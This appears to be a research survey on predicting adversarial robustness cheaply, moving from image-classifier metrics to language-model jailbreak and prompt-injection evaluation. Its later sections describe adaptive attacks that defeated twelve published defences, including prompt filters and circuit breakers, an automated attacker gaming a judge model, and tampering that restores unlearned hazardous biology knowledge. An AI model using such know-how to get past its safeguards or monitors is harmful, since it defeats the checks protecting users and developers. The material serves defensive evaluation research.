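- the optimiser (standard, or a version that also trains the network to tolerate harmful changes to its weights)
- the batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256)
- whether training included randomly cropped and flipped images
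- whether it included extra images
- whether it stopped early, before robustness on new images began to fall

Ordinary training uses no attack steps, so there are seven combinations of method and steps, which gives 3 × 7 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,344 networks. Of these, 192 are undefended.

### The gap between training and test robustness

Adversarially trained networks often overfit. Some of the 1,344 networks resisted ten-step PGD on every training image, but none had more than 65 percent robust accuracy on test images. Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to explain this difference, the robust generalisation gap:

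gap = robust accuracy on training images − robust accuracy on test images.

A network can have a small gap without being robust. An undefended network with 0 percent on both training and test images has a gap of zero. A network with 100 percent on training images and 50 percent on test images is far more robust, but its gap is 50 points. A measure could therefore predict the gap perfectly and still rank the undefended network higher.

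The average confidence margin on attacked training images correlated most closely with the gap (Kendall's τ = 0.79). Much of this correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined. The margin is positive only when the network classifies the attacked image correctly, so its average closely follows robust accuracy on training images, which is the first term of the gap.

Kim and colleagues recommend the size of the input gradient as a more dependable guide to the gap. Its τ was −0.42, so networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps. It also had the strongest correlation when they compared networks with similar losses on attacked training images. But its correlation with test robust accuracy was only −0.17, so networks with larger gradients also tended to be slightly less robust.

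### Which measures need an attack?

Anyone choosing between models needs to know their test robust accuracy, which Kim and colleagues cover in an appendix. The measures in Kim and colleagues' paper fall into five families.

Weight norms use only the network's weights. The path norm is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and the input is an image made of ones. Two others are the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch an input) and the product of their Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of each layer's squared weights).

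The margin measures are computed from the network's confidence. The probability margin applies a sigmoid to each logit, then subtracts the highest value among the wrong classes from the correct class's value. The inverse margin is 1/γ², where γ is the margin that 10 percent of the images fall below. Boundary thickness is the length of the part of the straight line from an image to its attacked copy where the confidence gap stays within a set range.

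Smoothness measures show how much the output changes within the perturbation budget. One is a local Lipschitz estimate, which is similar to the slope in CLEVER but uses PGD instead of random sampling to find the steepest change.

To measure flatness, researchers change a network's weights instead of its input. Many researchers expect a network to do better on new images if small changes to its weights barely affect its loss. Sharpness is the rise in loss after moving the weights one step in a harmful direction. The noise score is 1/σ, where σ is the largest amount of random weight noise that raises the error by less than 10 percentage points. Gradient norms measure how steeply the loss changes with the input or the weights.

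The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and test robust accuracy. A measure is in the last column if its definition involves PGD or if Kim and colleagues calculated it on attacked images.

| Family | Measure | No attack needed | Attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Number of parameters | 0.02 | |
| | Path norm | 0.02 | |
| | Product of spectral norms | −0.15 | |
| | Product of Frobenius norms | 0.07 | |
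| | Distance from initial weights | 0.10 | |
| Margin | Cross-entropy loss | 0.14 | −0.58 |
| | Inverse margin | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| | Probability margin | −0.14 | 0.60 |
| | Boundary thickness | | 0.32 |
| Smoothness | Change in output probabilities | | −0.45 |
| | Local Lipschitz estimate | | −0.40 |
| Flatness | Noise score | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| | Sharpness | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| | Scale-invariant sharpness | 0.33 | −0.21 |
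| | Average flatness | | −0.42 |
| Gradient norm | Input gradient | −0.17 | −0.38 |
| | Weight gradient | 0.37 | −0.28 |

### From correlation to error rate

If there are no ties, every pair is in either the right order or the wrong one, so the definition of Kendall's τ gives

share of pairs in the right order = (1 + τ) / 2.

The inverse margin on clean images, the best attack-free measure, ranks 72 percent of pairs correctly (1.44/2), compared with 50 percent for guessing. The 1,344 networks form 902,496 pairs, so the measure ranks about 250,000 of them wrongly. The undefended networks probably tie at close to zero robust accuracy, but pairs of undefended networks are only 2 percent of the total.

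The path norm ranks 51 percent of network pairs correctly by robustness. The input gradient ranks 58.5 percent correctly, provided the user knows that a smaller gradient indicates a more robust network. The best attack-based measures rank about 80 percent correctly.

But the attack-based measures don't save computation. Kim and colleagues calculated them on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which takes five times as many attack steps as measuring robust accuracy directly on the 10,000 test images with the same attack. The measures may still help explain why a network is robust.

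### Less confident networks were more robust

A high inverse margin means a small margin, so its positive correlation with robustness is evidence against the idea that confident networks are harder to attack. The probability margin on clean images also correlates negatively with robustness, at −0.14. If two of the 1,344 networks were compared, the one with the larger probability margin would be the less robust one 57 percent of the time. This margin is almost the same quantity as the uncalibrated GREAT Score, which correlated positively with robust accuracy in its designers' test.

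The comparison is inexact because Kim and colleagues used training images and included undefended networks, while GREAT Score uses generated images. Even so, the result is strong evidence against using average confidence to compare networks trained in different ways.

The other leading attack-free measures also correlate with robustness in an unexpected direction. Networks with larger weight gradients and sharper minima on clean images tended to be more robust. This is probably because all these measures partly reflect how closely a network has fitted its clean training images. A close fit produces large margins and small weight gradients, and is typical of undefended networks and those trained for too long.

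### Poor estimates of the level

Kim and colleagues also used linear regression to test how well the measures estimate the level of robustness. For the gap, R² (the share of the variation that a fitted line explains) was between 0.86 and 0.91, depending on which measure they added to the loss on attacked training images. For test robust accuracy, it was only 0.04 to 0.48.

The inverse margin had an R² of 0.05, despite being the best attack-free measure for ranking. One likely reason is that it grows very quickly as the margin approaches zero, from 100 at a margin of 0.1 to 10,000 at a margin of 0.01, while robust accuracy can't rise above 100 percent.

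### Simpson's paradox

A measure can rank networks correctly within every group and still fail when the groups are combined. This is called Simpson's paradox. Suppose a researcher trains three networks with each of two methods:

| Training method | Values of the measure | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 50, 52, 54 |
| B | 7, 8, 9 | 40, 42, 44 |

Within each method, a higher value always means a more robust network, so a researcher who tested only one method would find a τ of 1 and conclude that the measure was perfect. But method B produces higher values and less robust networks than method A, so all nine pairs that mix the methods are in the wrong order. Only the six pairs within a method are in the right order, which gives an overall τ of (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

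Kim and colleagues looked for such effects by keeping one training choice fixed while the others varied, and by varying one choice while the others stayed fixed. The table gives the average τ with test robust accuracy for three of the measures.

| Networks compared | Path norm | Inverse margin, clean images | Noise score, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Same architecture | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
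| Same training method | −0.20 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Same number of attack steps | −0.33 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Same early-stopping choice | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Only architecture differs | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Only training method differs | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Only early stopping differs | −0.43 | 0.71 | 0.11 |

The path norm's overall correlation with robustness is almost zero, but it combines two opposite trends. Among networks that differ only in early stopping, those with a larger path norm are usually less robust, probably because long training increases the weights while robustness on new images falls. Among networks with the same early-stopping choice, those with a larger path norm tend to be more robust.

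The inverse margin is much more stable, but it works best for detecting whether training stopped early. When two models differ only in architecture, it ranks them correctly about 62 percent of the time, so it is little help in choosing an architecture.

The noise score on attacked images mainly separates defended networks from undefended ones. An attack already makes an undefended network misclassify almost every image, so weight noise can't raise its error by another 10 points and the score stays very low. Among networks trained with the same method, the correlation falls from 0.61 to 0.29.

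Architecture matters more for the weight norms than for the other measures. The logarithm of the product of Frobenius norms ranges from about 50 to 100 for the smallest network and from 140 to 200 for one of the larger ones, so differences between the two networks mostly reflect their size. Keeping the architecture fixed raises the correlation with test robust accuracy from 0.07 to 0.22, which is still weak.

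*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in predicting ordinary accuracy. As network width increased, the average distance to the decision boundary rose along with test accuracy, while the weight norms followed a different pattern. But the paper used attacks to estimate this distance, so measuring it that way doesn't avoid the computation that attacks require.

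### The limits of ten-step PGD

All the correlations for the 1,344 networks use ten-step PGD as the reference. Kim and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on them would have taken at least a year on six graphics processors, so they compared the two attacks on 30 RobustBench models instead. The gaps from PGD and AutoAttack were almost proportional for 28 of these models. One of the two exceptions was trained to maximise the distance between its training images and the decision boundary, as were the two networks on which margin consistency failed.

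This check is reassuring about published models, but RobustBench excludes many networks with masked gradients. The 1,344 networks include 384 trained with TRADES, all with batches of 256 images or fewer. Li and colleagues found that TRADES masks gradients more often with small batches, so some of the 1,344 may be less robust than PGD suggests. That could make a measure look better or worse than it is.

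### Flatness measures before and after the study

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) had earlier reported a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between robustness and the paper's measure, average flatness. For normally distributed data, this corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.68. Kim and colleagues found a much weaker relationship in the same direction, with a τ of 0.42, in a larger and more varied set of networks.

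Average flatness is also very slow to compute. For every image, Kim and colleagues ran PGD on the original network and on ten copies with randomly altered weights. On the full training set, this takes 55 times as many attack steps as measuring test robust accuracy with PGD.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, proposed combining weight norms with flatness:

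WCI = Σₖ √( ‖Wₖ‖² · Tr(Hₖ) ).

Here ‖Wₖ‖ is the Frobenius norm of layer k's weights, and Tr(Hₖ) is the total curvature of the loss with respect to those weights. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's changes both quantities without changing the network's outputs. Combining the two quantities cancels these changes. If the first layer has a squared norm of 100 and a curvature of 4, its term is √(100 × 4) = 20. After doubling, the squared norm is 400 and the curvature is 1, so the term is still 20.

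Xu and Zhang calculate the curvature in WCI on attacked images, so the index is not attack-free. They tracked the index while training one architecture on three datasets, and it rose and fell with the gap. They did not test whether it can rank many different networks.

Using WCI to adjust the learning rate during training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training from 46.4 to 53.0 percent. But the standard schedule had also reached 53.0 percent before overfitting began, so early stopping would have achieved nearly the same result.

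Earlier combinations of flatness and weight norms had limited success even at predicting ordinary generalisation. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) cites a study of more than 10,000 networks in which two such combinations had average Kendall correlations of 0.36 and 0.40.

Some flatness scores can change even when the network's behaviour does not. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a score proportional to the sum of the squared weights in the last layer. Suppose this layer has one weight for each of two classes, 1 and −1, so the sum is 2. Adding 10 to both weights raises both logits equally and leaves every probability unchanged, but the sum becomes 11² + 9² = 202, which makes the score 101 times higher. Subtracting the average weight before computing the score removes the problem.

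Opazo also found an error in a robustness certificate based on this score. The certificate assumes that the slope of the loss is zero once training has finished. However, the average slope over the training set can be zero even when the slopes for individual images are large, because they can cancel out. In Opazo's counterexample, a small change to the input raises the loss by more than 210 times the amount the certificate allows. The error also matters in trained networks. When Opazo changed each image's last-layer features by up to 0.3 percent in the most harmful direction in five CIFAR-10 networks, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term alone predicted.

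### Predicting robustness from the architecture

Another group of measures is meant to predict robustness before training begins. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) tested 15 of these on 6,466 small network designs. Most need only one forward and one backward pass through an untrained network. The attack results came from an existing dataset that covers trained versions of all the designs.

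The table gives R² on CIFAR-10 designs held back for testing, with a budget of 1/255. The first row uses only the most important measure for each target. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

| Predictor | Ordinary accuracy | One-step attack | PGD | APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One measure | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.31 | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| All 15 measures | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

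On some datasets, a single measure predicted ordinary accuracy well but was useless for predicting robustness to the stronger gradient attacks. On a small version of ImageNet, however, the best measure had an R² of 0.64 for robustness to APGD, slightly higher than its 0.61 for ordinary accuracy.

Combining all 15 measures predicted robustness much better, but Lukasik and colleagues first had to fit the predictor to attack results for about 5,200 designs. The fitted predictor could save time for a developer screening thousands of similar designs. It does not help compare training methods, because the measures are calculated before training.

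### Has any measure held up on new models?

No attack-free measure has yet been shown to reliably predict test robust accuracy under a strong attack across a large and varied set of new models. The inverse margin was the best predictor across the 1,344 networks, but it still needs to be tested in the same way on networks that other people have trained.

Kim and colleagues also checked their measures on more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but only against the gap. The input gradient, the loss and the probability margin remained correlated with the gap on all three datasets, but the path norm's τ fell from 0.35 in the original networks to 0.02 for CIFAR-10 and 0.09 for CIFAR-100. Boundary thickness had already failed to predict the gap across the 1,344 networks. It predicted the gap well for networks trained with Mądry's method, the only kind its designers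 had tested, but not for those trained with TRADES or MART.

Ordinary accuracy is also an unreliable guide to robustness. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet models and found that more accurate models tended to be more robust. But 11 adversarially trained models were less accurate than ordinary versions of the same designs (74 versus 82 percent) and more robust, with 52 percent of their correct answers surviving attack, versus 12 percent for the ordinary versions. Model size correlated positively with robustness in this study but had almost no correlation with it among the 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, although those covered only three architectures.

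The evidence that shape bias predicts robustness is more consistent. Shape bias is the tendency to classify an object by its shape when its texture suggests another class, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. It can be measured with a set of such pictures, without running an attack. Hesse and colleagues found that models with more shape bias were more robust to gradient attacks. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) found the same with AutoAttack on 118 ImageNet models.

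Hoak and colleagues compared robustness with 106 tests of how closely a model resembles human or animal vision, or how well it handles other visual tasks. Average scores were poor predictors. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13 percent of the variation in robust accuracy, and average performance on other visual tasks at most 27 percent. Tests of shape and texture were among the strongest individual predictors, even at the largest perturbation budget, 1/255. The researchers kept the budget this small because larger ones would have left little difference between the models.

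The correlation may exist largely because adversarial training increases shape bias. In the 11 matched comparisons by Hesse and colleagues, adversarial training raised the share of decisions based on shape from 29 to 72 percent. Shape bias could therefore help identify adversarially trained models but fail to rank them by robustness. To test this, researchers would need to measure shape bias on a large set of defended models and compare the ranking with AutoAttack's at the usual budget.

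## Can cheap tests predict how language models fare against strong attacks?

Proxies for image classifiers are usually meant to predict robust accuracy under small changes to the pixels, but language models have no standard target like this. Evaluators mostly study prompt injection (hidden instructions) and jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For both, they report an attack success rate, which depends on the attacks, the number of attempts and the method of judging the answers.

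### Why text is harder to test

An attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a word with another word, so a small step along the gradient usually doesn't produce text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommends attacks that work on the wording directly. Trying every input is also impossible, because there are more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read) than particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*).

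Strong attacks on language models therefore take much more compute than attacks on image classifiers. One well-known gradient attack uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, on a single prompt. That is over 30 times AutoAttack's maximum for an image, and each query runs a far larger model.

It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. An image classifier's answer can be checked against its label, but someone has to decide whether text is harmful, and evaluators usually leave this to another language model. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) avoids such judges because their accuracy often falls to chance when the attack, the model or the data changes. Attackers can also exploit a judge. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, an automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, from which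 the researchers learned nothing about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) therefore samples several answers and counts the worst one.

### Three proxies and six attacks

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of low-compute proxies for language models. The study ran six published attacks on 33 open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests. The attacks made 727 attempts per request, and a request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. Some of the models were defended with adversarial training or circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful answers.

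An attempt counted as successful only if two judge models both classified the answer as harmful. This precaution matters because there were so many attempts. A single judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, independently each time, would have a 52 percent chance of flagging at least one of 727 harmless answers.

Beyer and colleagues compared the results with three proxies:

- Plain requests ask for the harmful content once, with no disguise.
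- Prefilled answers supply the opening words of the model's reply.
- Embedding-space attacks use gradients to alter the numbers into which the model converts the request. They need access to the model's internals and don't produce text that a real attacker could type.

The table gives each proxy's rank correlation with the six attacks' combined success rate for models from six families. It also gives the average time per request on one graphics processor.

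| Test | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Prefilled answers | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Embedding-space attacks | 0.90 | 0.73 | 5 |
| All six attacks | | | 1,731 |

For 300 requests, the six attacks take six days per model, embedding-space attacks take 25 minutes and plain requests take five minutes. Yet plain requests ranked the models most accurately. Their τ of 0.83 means that, ignoring ties, they put about 92 percent of pairs in the right order. The best attack-free measure for the 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks had a τ of only 0.44.

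The difference arises partly because plain requests test the same behaviour as the attacks, whereas a logit margin or a weight norm has no such direct link to the outcome. A model that gives a harmful answer to a plain request will almost certainly give at least one during 727 attack attempts, so part of the correlation comes from this overlap.

Plain requests are much worse at estimating the level of robustness. They generally succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, except on models that the six attacks broke almost completely. They almost never succeeded on several variants of Llama 3 8B, and Pearson's r among the variants was only 0.62. Embedding-space attacks gave a better linear fit, with an r of 0.87 across families.

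The low success rates also explain why plain requests need a large sample. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests ranked models better than the other proxies did only when the sample had 50 or more requests. Suppose a model complies with 2 percent of plain requests. It has a 36 percent chance of refusing all 50 requests in a sample, which would make it look the same as a model that never complies. With 300 requests, that chance falls to 0.2 percent. More robust models need larger samples. If a model complies with one request in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

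A developer could also use the proxies to decide when to stop training. Beyer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers for between 1 and 300 steps and tested it at several points. All three proxies broadly tracked the six attacks' success rate, and plain requests were again the best proxy for ranking the checkpoints. The developer could screen every checkpoint in minutes and run the full set of attacks only on the most promising ones. A similar test with adversarial training covered only four checkpoints.

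These results show that proxies can predict the success of known attacks, but not that they can replace attacks. The six attacks ran at their recommended settings on every model, and nobody adapted them to a particular defence. An attacker who has studied the defence may have a very different success rate. Plain requests are also the only attack-free proxy of the three, because prefilling and embedding-space attacks are themselves attacks.

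### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues tested how much adaptation matters. They chose twelve published defences of four kinds and attacked each with the methods that seemed most likely to work, drawn from gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human red-teaming (people trying to break the system by hand). The table shows the automated attacks' success rates in percent. The results for the filters and the first two prompting defences come from systems built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON's result comes from Llama 3.3 70B.

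| Approach | Defences and attack success |
|---|---|
| Instructions that remind the model of its task or tell it to be safe | Spotlighting 99, Prompt Sandwiching 95, RPO 98 |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100, StruQ 100, MetaSecAlign 96 |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI 90, PromptGuard 94, Model Armor 90, PIGuard 71 |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel over 80, MELON 95 |

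The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign had reported 2 percent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with hidden instructions. Data Sentinel had reported that its detector missed almost no attacks. The table's figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy in performing the attacker's task instead of the user's. That accuracy was about the same as for an undefended model.

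Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker had no information about it and 95 percent of the time when the attacker knew its design.

The figures can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure and the tests differ in difficulty. They also left out defences that make an AI agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside material. Their attack could not have succeeded against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, though such defences suit only a limited range of tasks.

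Choosing checkpoints with a proxy may not help a developer defend against adaptive attacks. Beyer and colleagues' proxies could identify the checkpoint that best resisted six standard attacks. But when Nasr and colleagues tested a circuit breaker model, an adaptive attack succeeded on every request. Against an attack that strong, all the checkpoints may fail equally, leaving no ranking for a proxy to predict.

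More than 500 people took part in the human red-teaming, which offered $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69 percent with up to 800 queries. The comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search.

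People might therefore lower the robustness estimates further for systems that the search failed to break. The search is also getting stronger, because AI agents can now write new attack algorithms.

### How misleading are fixed tests?

Results from Nasr and colleagues also allow a direct check of a fixed test as a proxy. They tested four models, each with no added defence and with each of seven defences, for a total of 32 systems. On every system, they ran one standard attack text from AgentDojo and then their adaptive search. The table shows some of the results as percentages of attempted scenarios.

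| Model | Added defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON | 0 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0 | 71 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0 | 75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PIGuard | 1 | 61 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Spotlighting | 1 | 99 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against 12 of the 32 systems, but the adaptive search succeeded against those 12 between 47 and 89 percent of the time. A score of zero on the fixed test was therefore almost no indication of how robust a system was.

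The fixed test was a better guide to the ranking. Excluding pairs of systems that tied on either test, the two tests agreed on the order of 81 percent of pairs, according to a calculation from the published figures. Most of this agreement comes from the 12 systems that scored zero on the fixed test, which were usually harder for the search to break too. Among the 20 systems that the fixed attack broke at least once, the tests agreed on only 60 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

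PIGuard had one of the larger effects on the adaptive search, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74 to 39 percent. An evaluator who looked only at attack success would miss this drop.

The results of a fixed test also depend on which models its attacks were first used to break. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models of late 2025. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models.

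A test built from attacks on weak models will therefore give all strong models similar scores near zero, so an evaluator can't rank them. Even the order of the weaker models can change. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest to attack in the competition, but two other models did worse on the fixed collection.

### Extrapolating from a few attempts

An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if the attacker keeps trying. Only 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in the competition, but participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Some researchers therefore use the results of a small number of attempts to estimate what a much larger number would achieve.

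Predicting success after many attempts requires knowing how the success rate varies across requests, not just its average. Suppose 1 percent of attempts succeed overall. If every request has a 1 percent chance on each attempt, 63 percent of requests will succeed at least once in 100 attempts on each. If half the requests have a 2 percent chance and the other half have none, the figure is 43 percent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) addresses this problem with a method that predicts success after many attempts from a few attempts on each request.

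*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest chance of a harmful answer to any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For two Claude models and their base versions, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Both sets of queries came from the same pool, so the result applies to an attacker who tries more queries of the same kind, but not to one who finds a new kind of attack.

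### Predicting from capability

If more capable models were harder to attack, an ordinary benchmark score could serve as a proxy for robustness. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues found that the attacker's capability matters too (*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, 2025). They had language models attack others in more than 600 pairings, with 29 models as targets. For each pairing, they took the best of four attack methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request.

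They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. To compare two scores, they converted each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtracted the target's from the attacker's. If δ is this capability gap, the typical relationship was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

When the attacker and the target both score 50 percent, δ is zero and the formula predicts a success rate of 31 percent. If the target scores 73 percent instead, δ is about −1 and the prediction falls to about 7.5 percent.

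Panfilov and colleagues tested the approach on models they had not used to fit the curve. The curve for the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for new reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. These models were all more capable than every attacker in the study, so the test covers only the part of the curve where attacks seldom succeed.

Four early Llama models were much more robust than predicted from their capability. Panfilov and colleagues think the cause was the models' safety training, which made the Llama 2 models refuse even some harmless requests and may have included adversarial training for Llama 3 8B. A capability score doesn't measure how much safety training a model has had, so it is least reliable for the models whose developers worked hardest on defence. Stronger attack methods also shifted the whole curve, so a prediction fitted to current attacks may overestimate robustness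 to later ones.

Other studies found weaker or inconsistent relationships. Across the 13 models in the prompt-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. With so few models, the correlation could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi. The more capable Claude models were more robust. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than capability.

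*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) shows that the answer also depends on the attack. More capable small models were much better at refusing plain harmful requests. Models trained on more text were better at resisting a simple noise-based attack, but not an attack spread over several conversation turns. Larger models were more vulnerable to one of the more sophisticated attacks. Testing with plain requests might therefore partly measure whether a model recognises harmful requests, and a capable model can recognise plain ones but still comply with disguised ones.

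### Predicting from a model's answers

Models that answer questions in similar ways may also have similar weaknesses. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used this idea to predict attack success for 79 models. The method works as follows:

1. Give all the models the same prompts, and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
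2. Measure how much each pair of models differs, and place similar models close together on a map.
3. Predict a new model's attack success rate from nearby models that evaluators have already tested in full.

The researchers split the models at random into 50 for fitting and 29 for testing, and repeated this 200 times. The task was to identify the quarter of models easiest to attack. A combined method using 50 prompts instead of 2,622 scored 0.94 on average. Guessing would score about 0.25, and perfect identification would score 1.

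The map contributed little to that score. The combined method takes a weighted average of the map's prediction and the success rate measured directly on the 50 prompts, and at this sample size the direct measurement had 84 percent of the weight. The map alone scored 0.87. It was most useful with five prompts or fewer, when a direct measurement is very noisy.

Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones for building the map. A method that uses only harmless prompts on the new model is attack-free for that model, although it still relies on attack results for the others. It may work by matching a model to a developer's style, since models from one developer often share safety training. In that case, it could miss a defence that changes how a model handles attacks but not how it answers ordinary questions.

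The attack success rate that Helm and colleagues predict also comes from a fixed set of prompts. They judged the answers with both a list of refusal phrases and a language model, and the two resulting rates had a correlation of 0.86. This agreement makes the measured rate more dependable, but the prompts were not adapted to each model's defences.

### Predicting from internal representations

RDI and ROBY measure how well an image classifier separates its classes internally. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, apply the same idea to safe and unsafe text. They combine a language model's internal activations from several layers, and calculate

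AQI = λ/XBI + (1 − λ)·CHI.

XBI is the spread within the two clusters divided by the squared distance between their centres. CHI compares the scatter between clusters with the scatter within them. Tight clusters that are far apart give a low XBI and a high CHI. The weight λ is normally 0.5. A high AQI is meant to show that the model clearly distinguishes safe from unsafe material.

Borah and colleagues compared AQI with the scores that language-model judges gave to the models' answers. In four experiments on versions of Llama 2 7B, AQI was 0.85, 0.78, 0.65 and 0.40, and one judge's scores were 0.80, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.39. Both measures rank the experiments in the same order, but the fourth experiment reused the model from the first and added hostile prompts, so the comparison covers only three models. It also tests AQI against a judge's scores rather than attack success rates.

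In another test, they trained a model further on ordinary conversations. AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68, while the judges' scores hardly changed. They interpret the drop in AQI as an early warning of hidden damage. Confirming this would require showing that the model had also become easier to attack.

The choice of text is another weakness, because the safe prompts are mostly general-knowledge and everyday questions, while the unsafe ones concern violence, hatred and crime. A model could separate the two sets by topic even if it had no tendency to refuse the unsafe prompts. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that topic can create misleading clusters, that advanced jailbreaks may evade the measure, and that scores from different models aren't comparable without calibration. In its current form, AQI is therefore unsuitable for ranking different models.

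*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses a measure more closely linked to attacks. It builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's internal representations largely governs whether the model refuses. The paper studies how one model's robustness changes with its operational state, and trains a probe to find a direction that separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones. The model's average position along this direction tracked the attack success rate across states, although the probe was not trained on those rates.

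This is evidence that internal representations carry information about robustness. But training the probe requires attack results, and the paper compares states of a model rather than models with different defences. The paper calls the relationship predictive and doesn't claim that the direction causes the differences. An attack that uses another mechanism could succeed without shifting the model's representations along that direction.

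### Predicting from model tampering

Che and colleagues propose testing language models with stronger attacks than the models will face in use. In these tampering attacks, the evaluator changes the model's weights or internal activations, which gives far more power than writing prompts. A model that withstands tampering may also withstand prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

They tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained with "unlearning" methods to forget hazardous biology. An attack succeeded if it recovered the lost knowledge. They measured this with a multiple-choice test, so they needed no judge model. They compared six tampering attacks with five attacks that change only the prompt.

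Two of the tampering attacks briefly retrain the model on relevant text. The better of the two matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that the defences' developers had not seen, and retraining did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65. In these experiments, the retraining results therefore usually did not underestimate what prompt attacks could achieve.

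A cautious estimate can still be far from the true level. For one of the best unlearning methods, accuracy on the biology test was 26 percent before any attack, 28 percent after the best prompt attack and 66 percent after the best tampering attack. The best tampering result also predicted the order of the methods poorly. When the leading versions from the eight methods were ranked by the best tampering attack and by the best prompt attack, the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of about −0.2, though eight models are too few to establish a trend.

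Gentler forms of tampering were better for ranking. The effects of retraining on harmless text, removing some of the weights and disturbing the internal activations all correlated with the success of prompt attacks. The correlations were weaker for the institute's attack, but those for removing weights and harmless retraining remained clear. Adding tampering results to a prediction based on prompt attacks raised its correlation with the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83.

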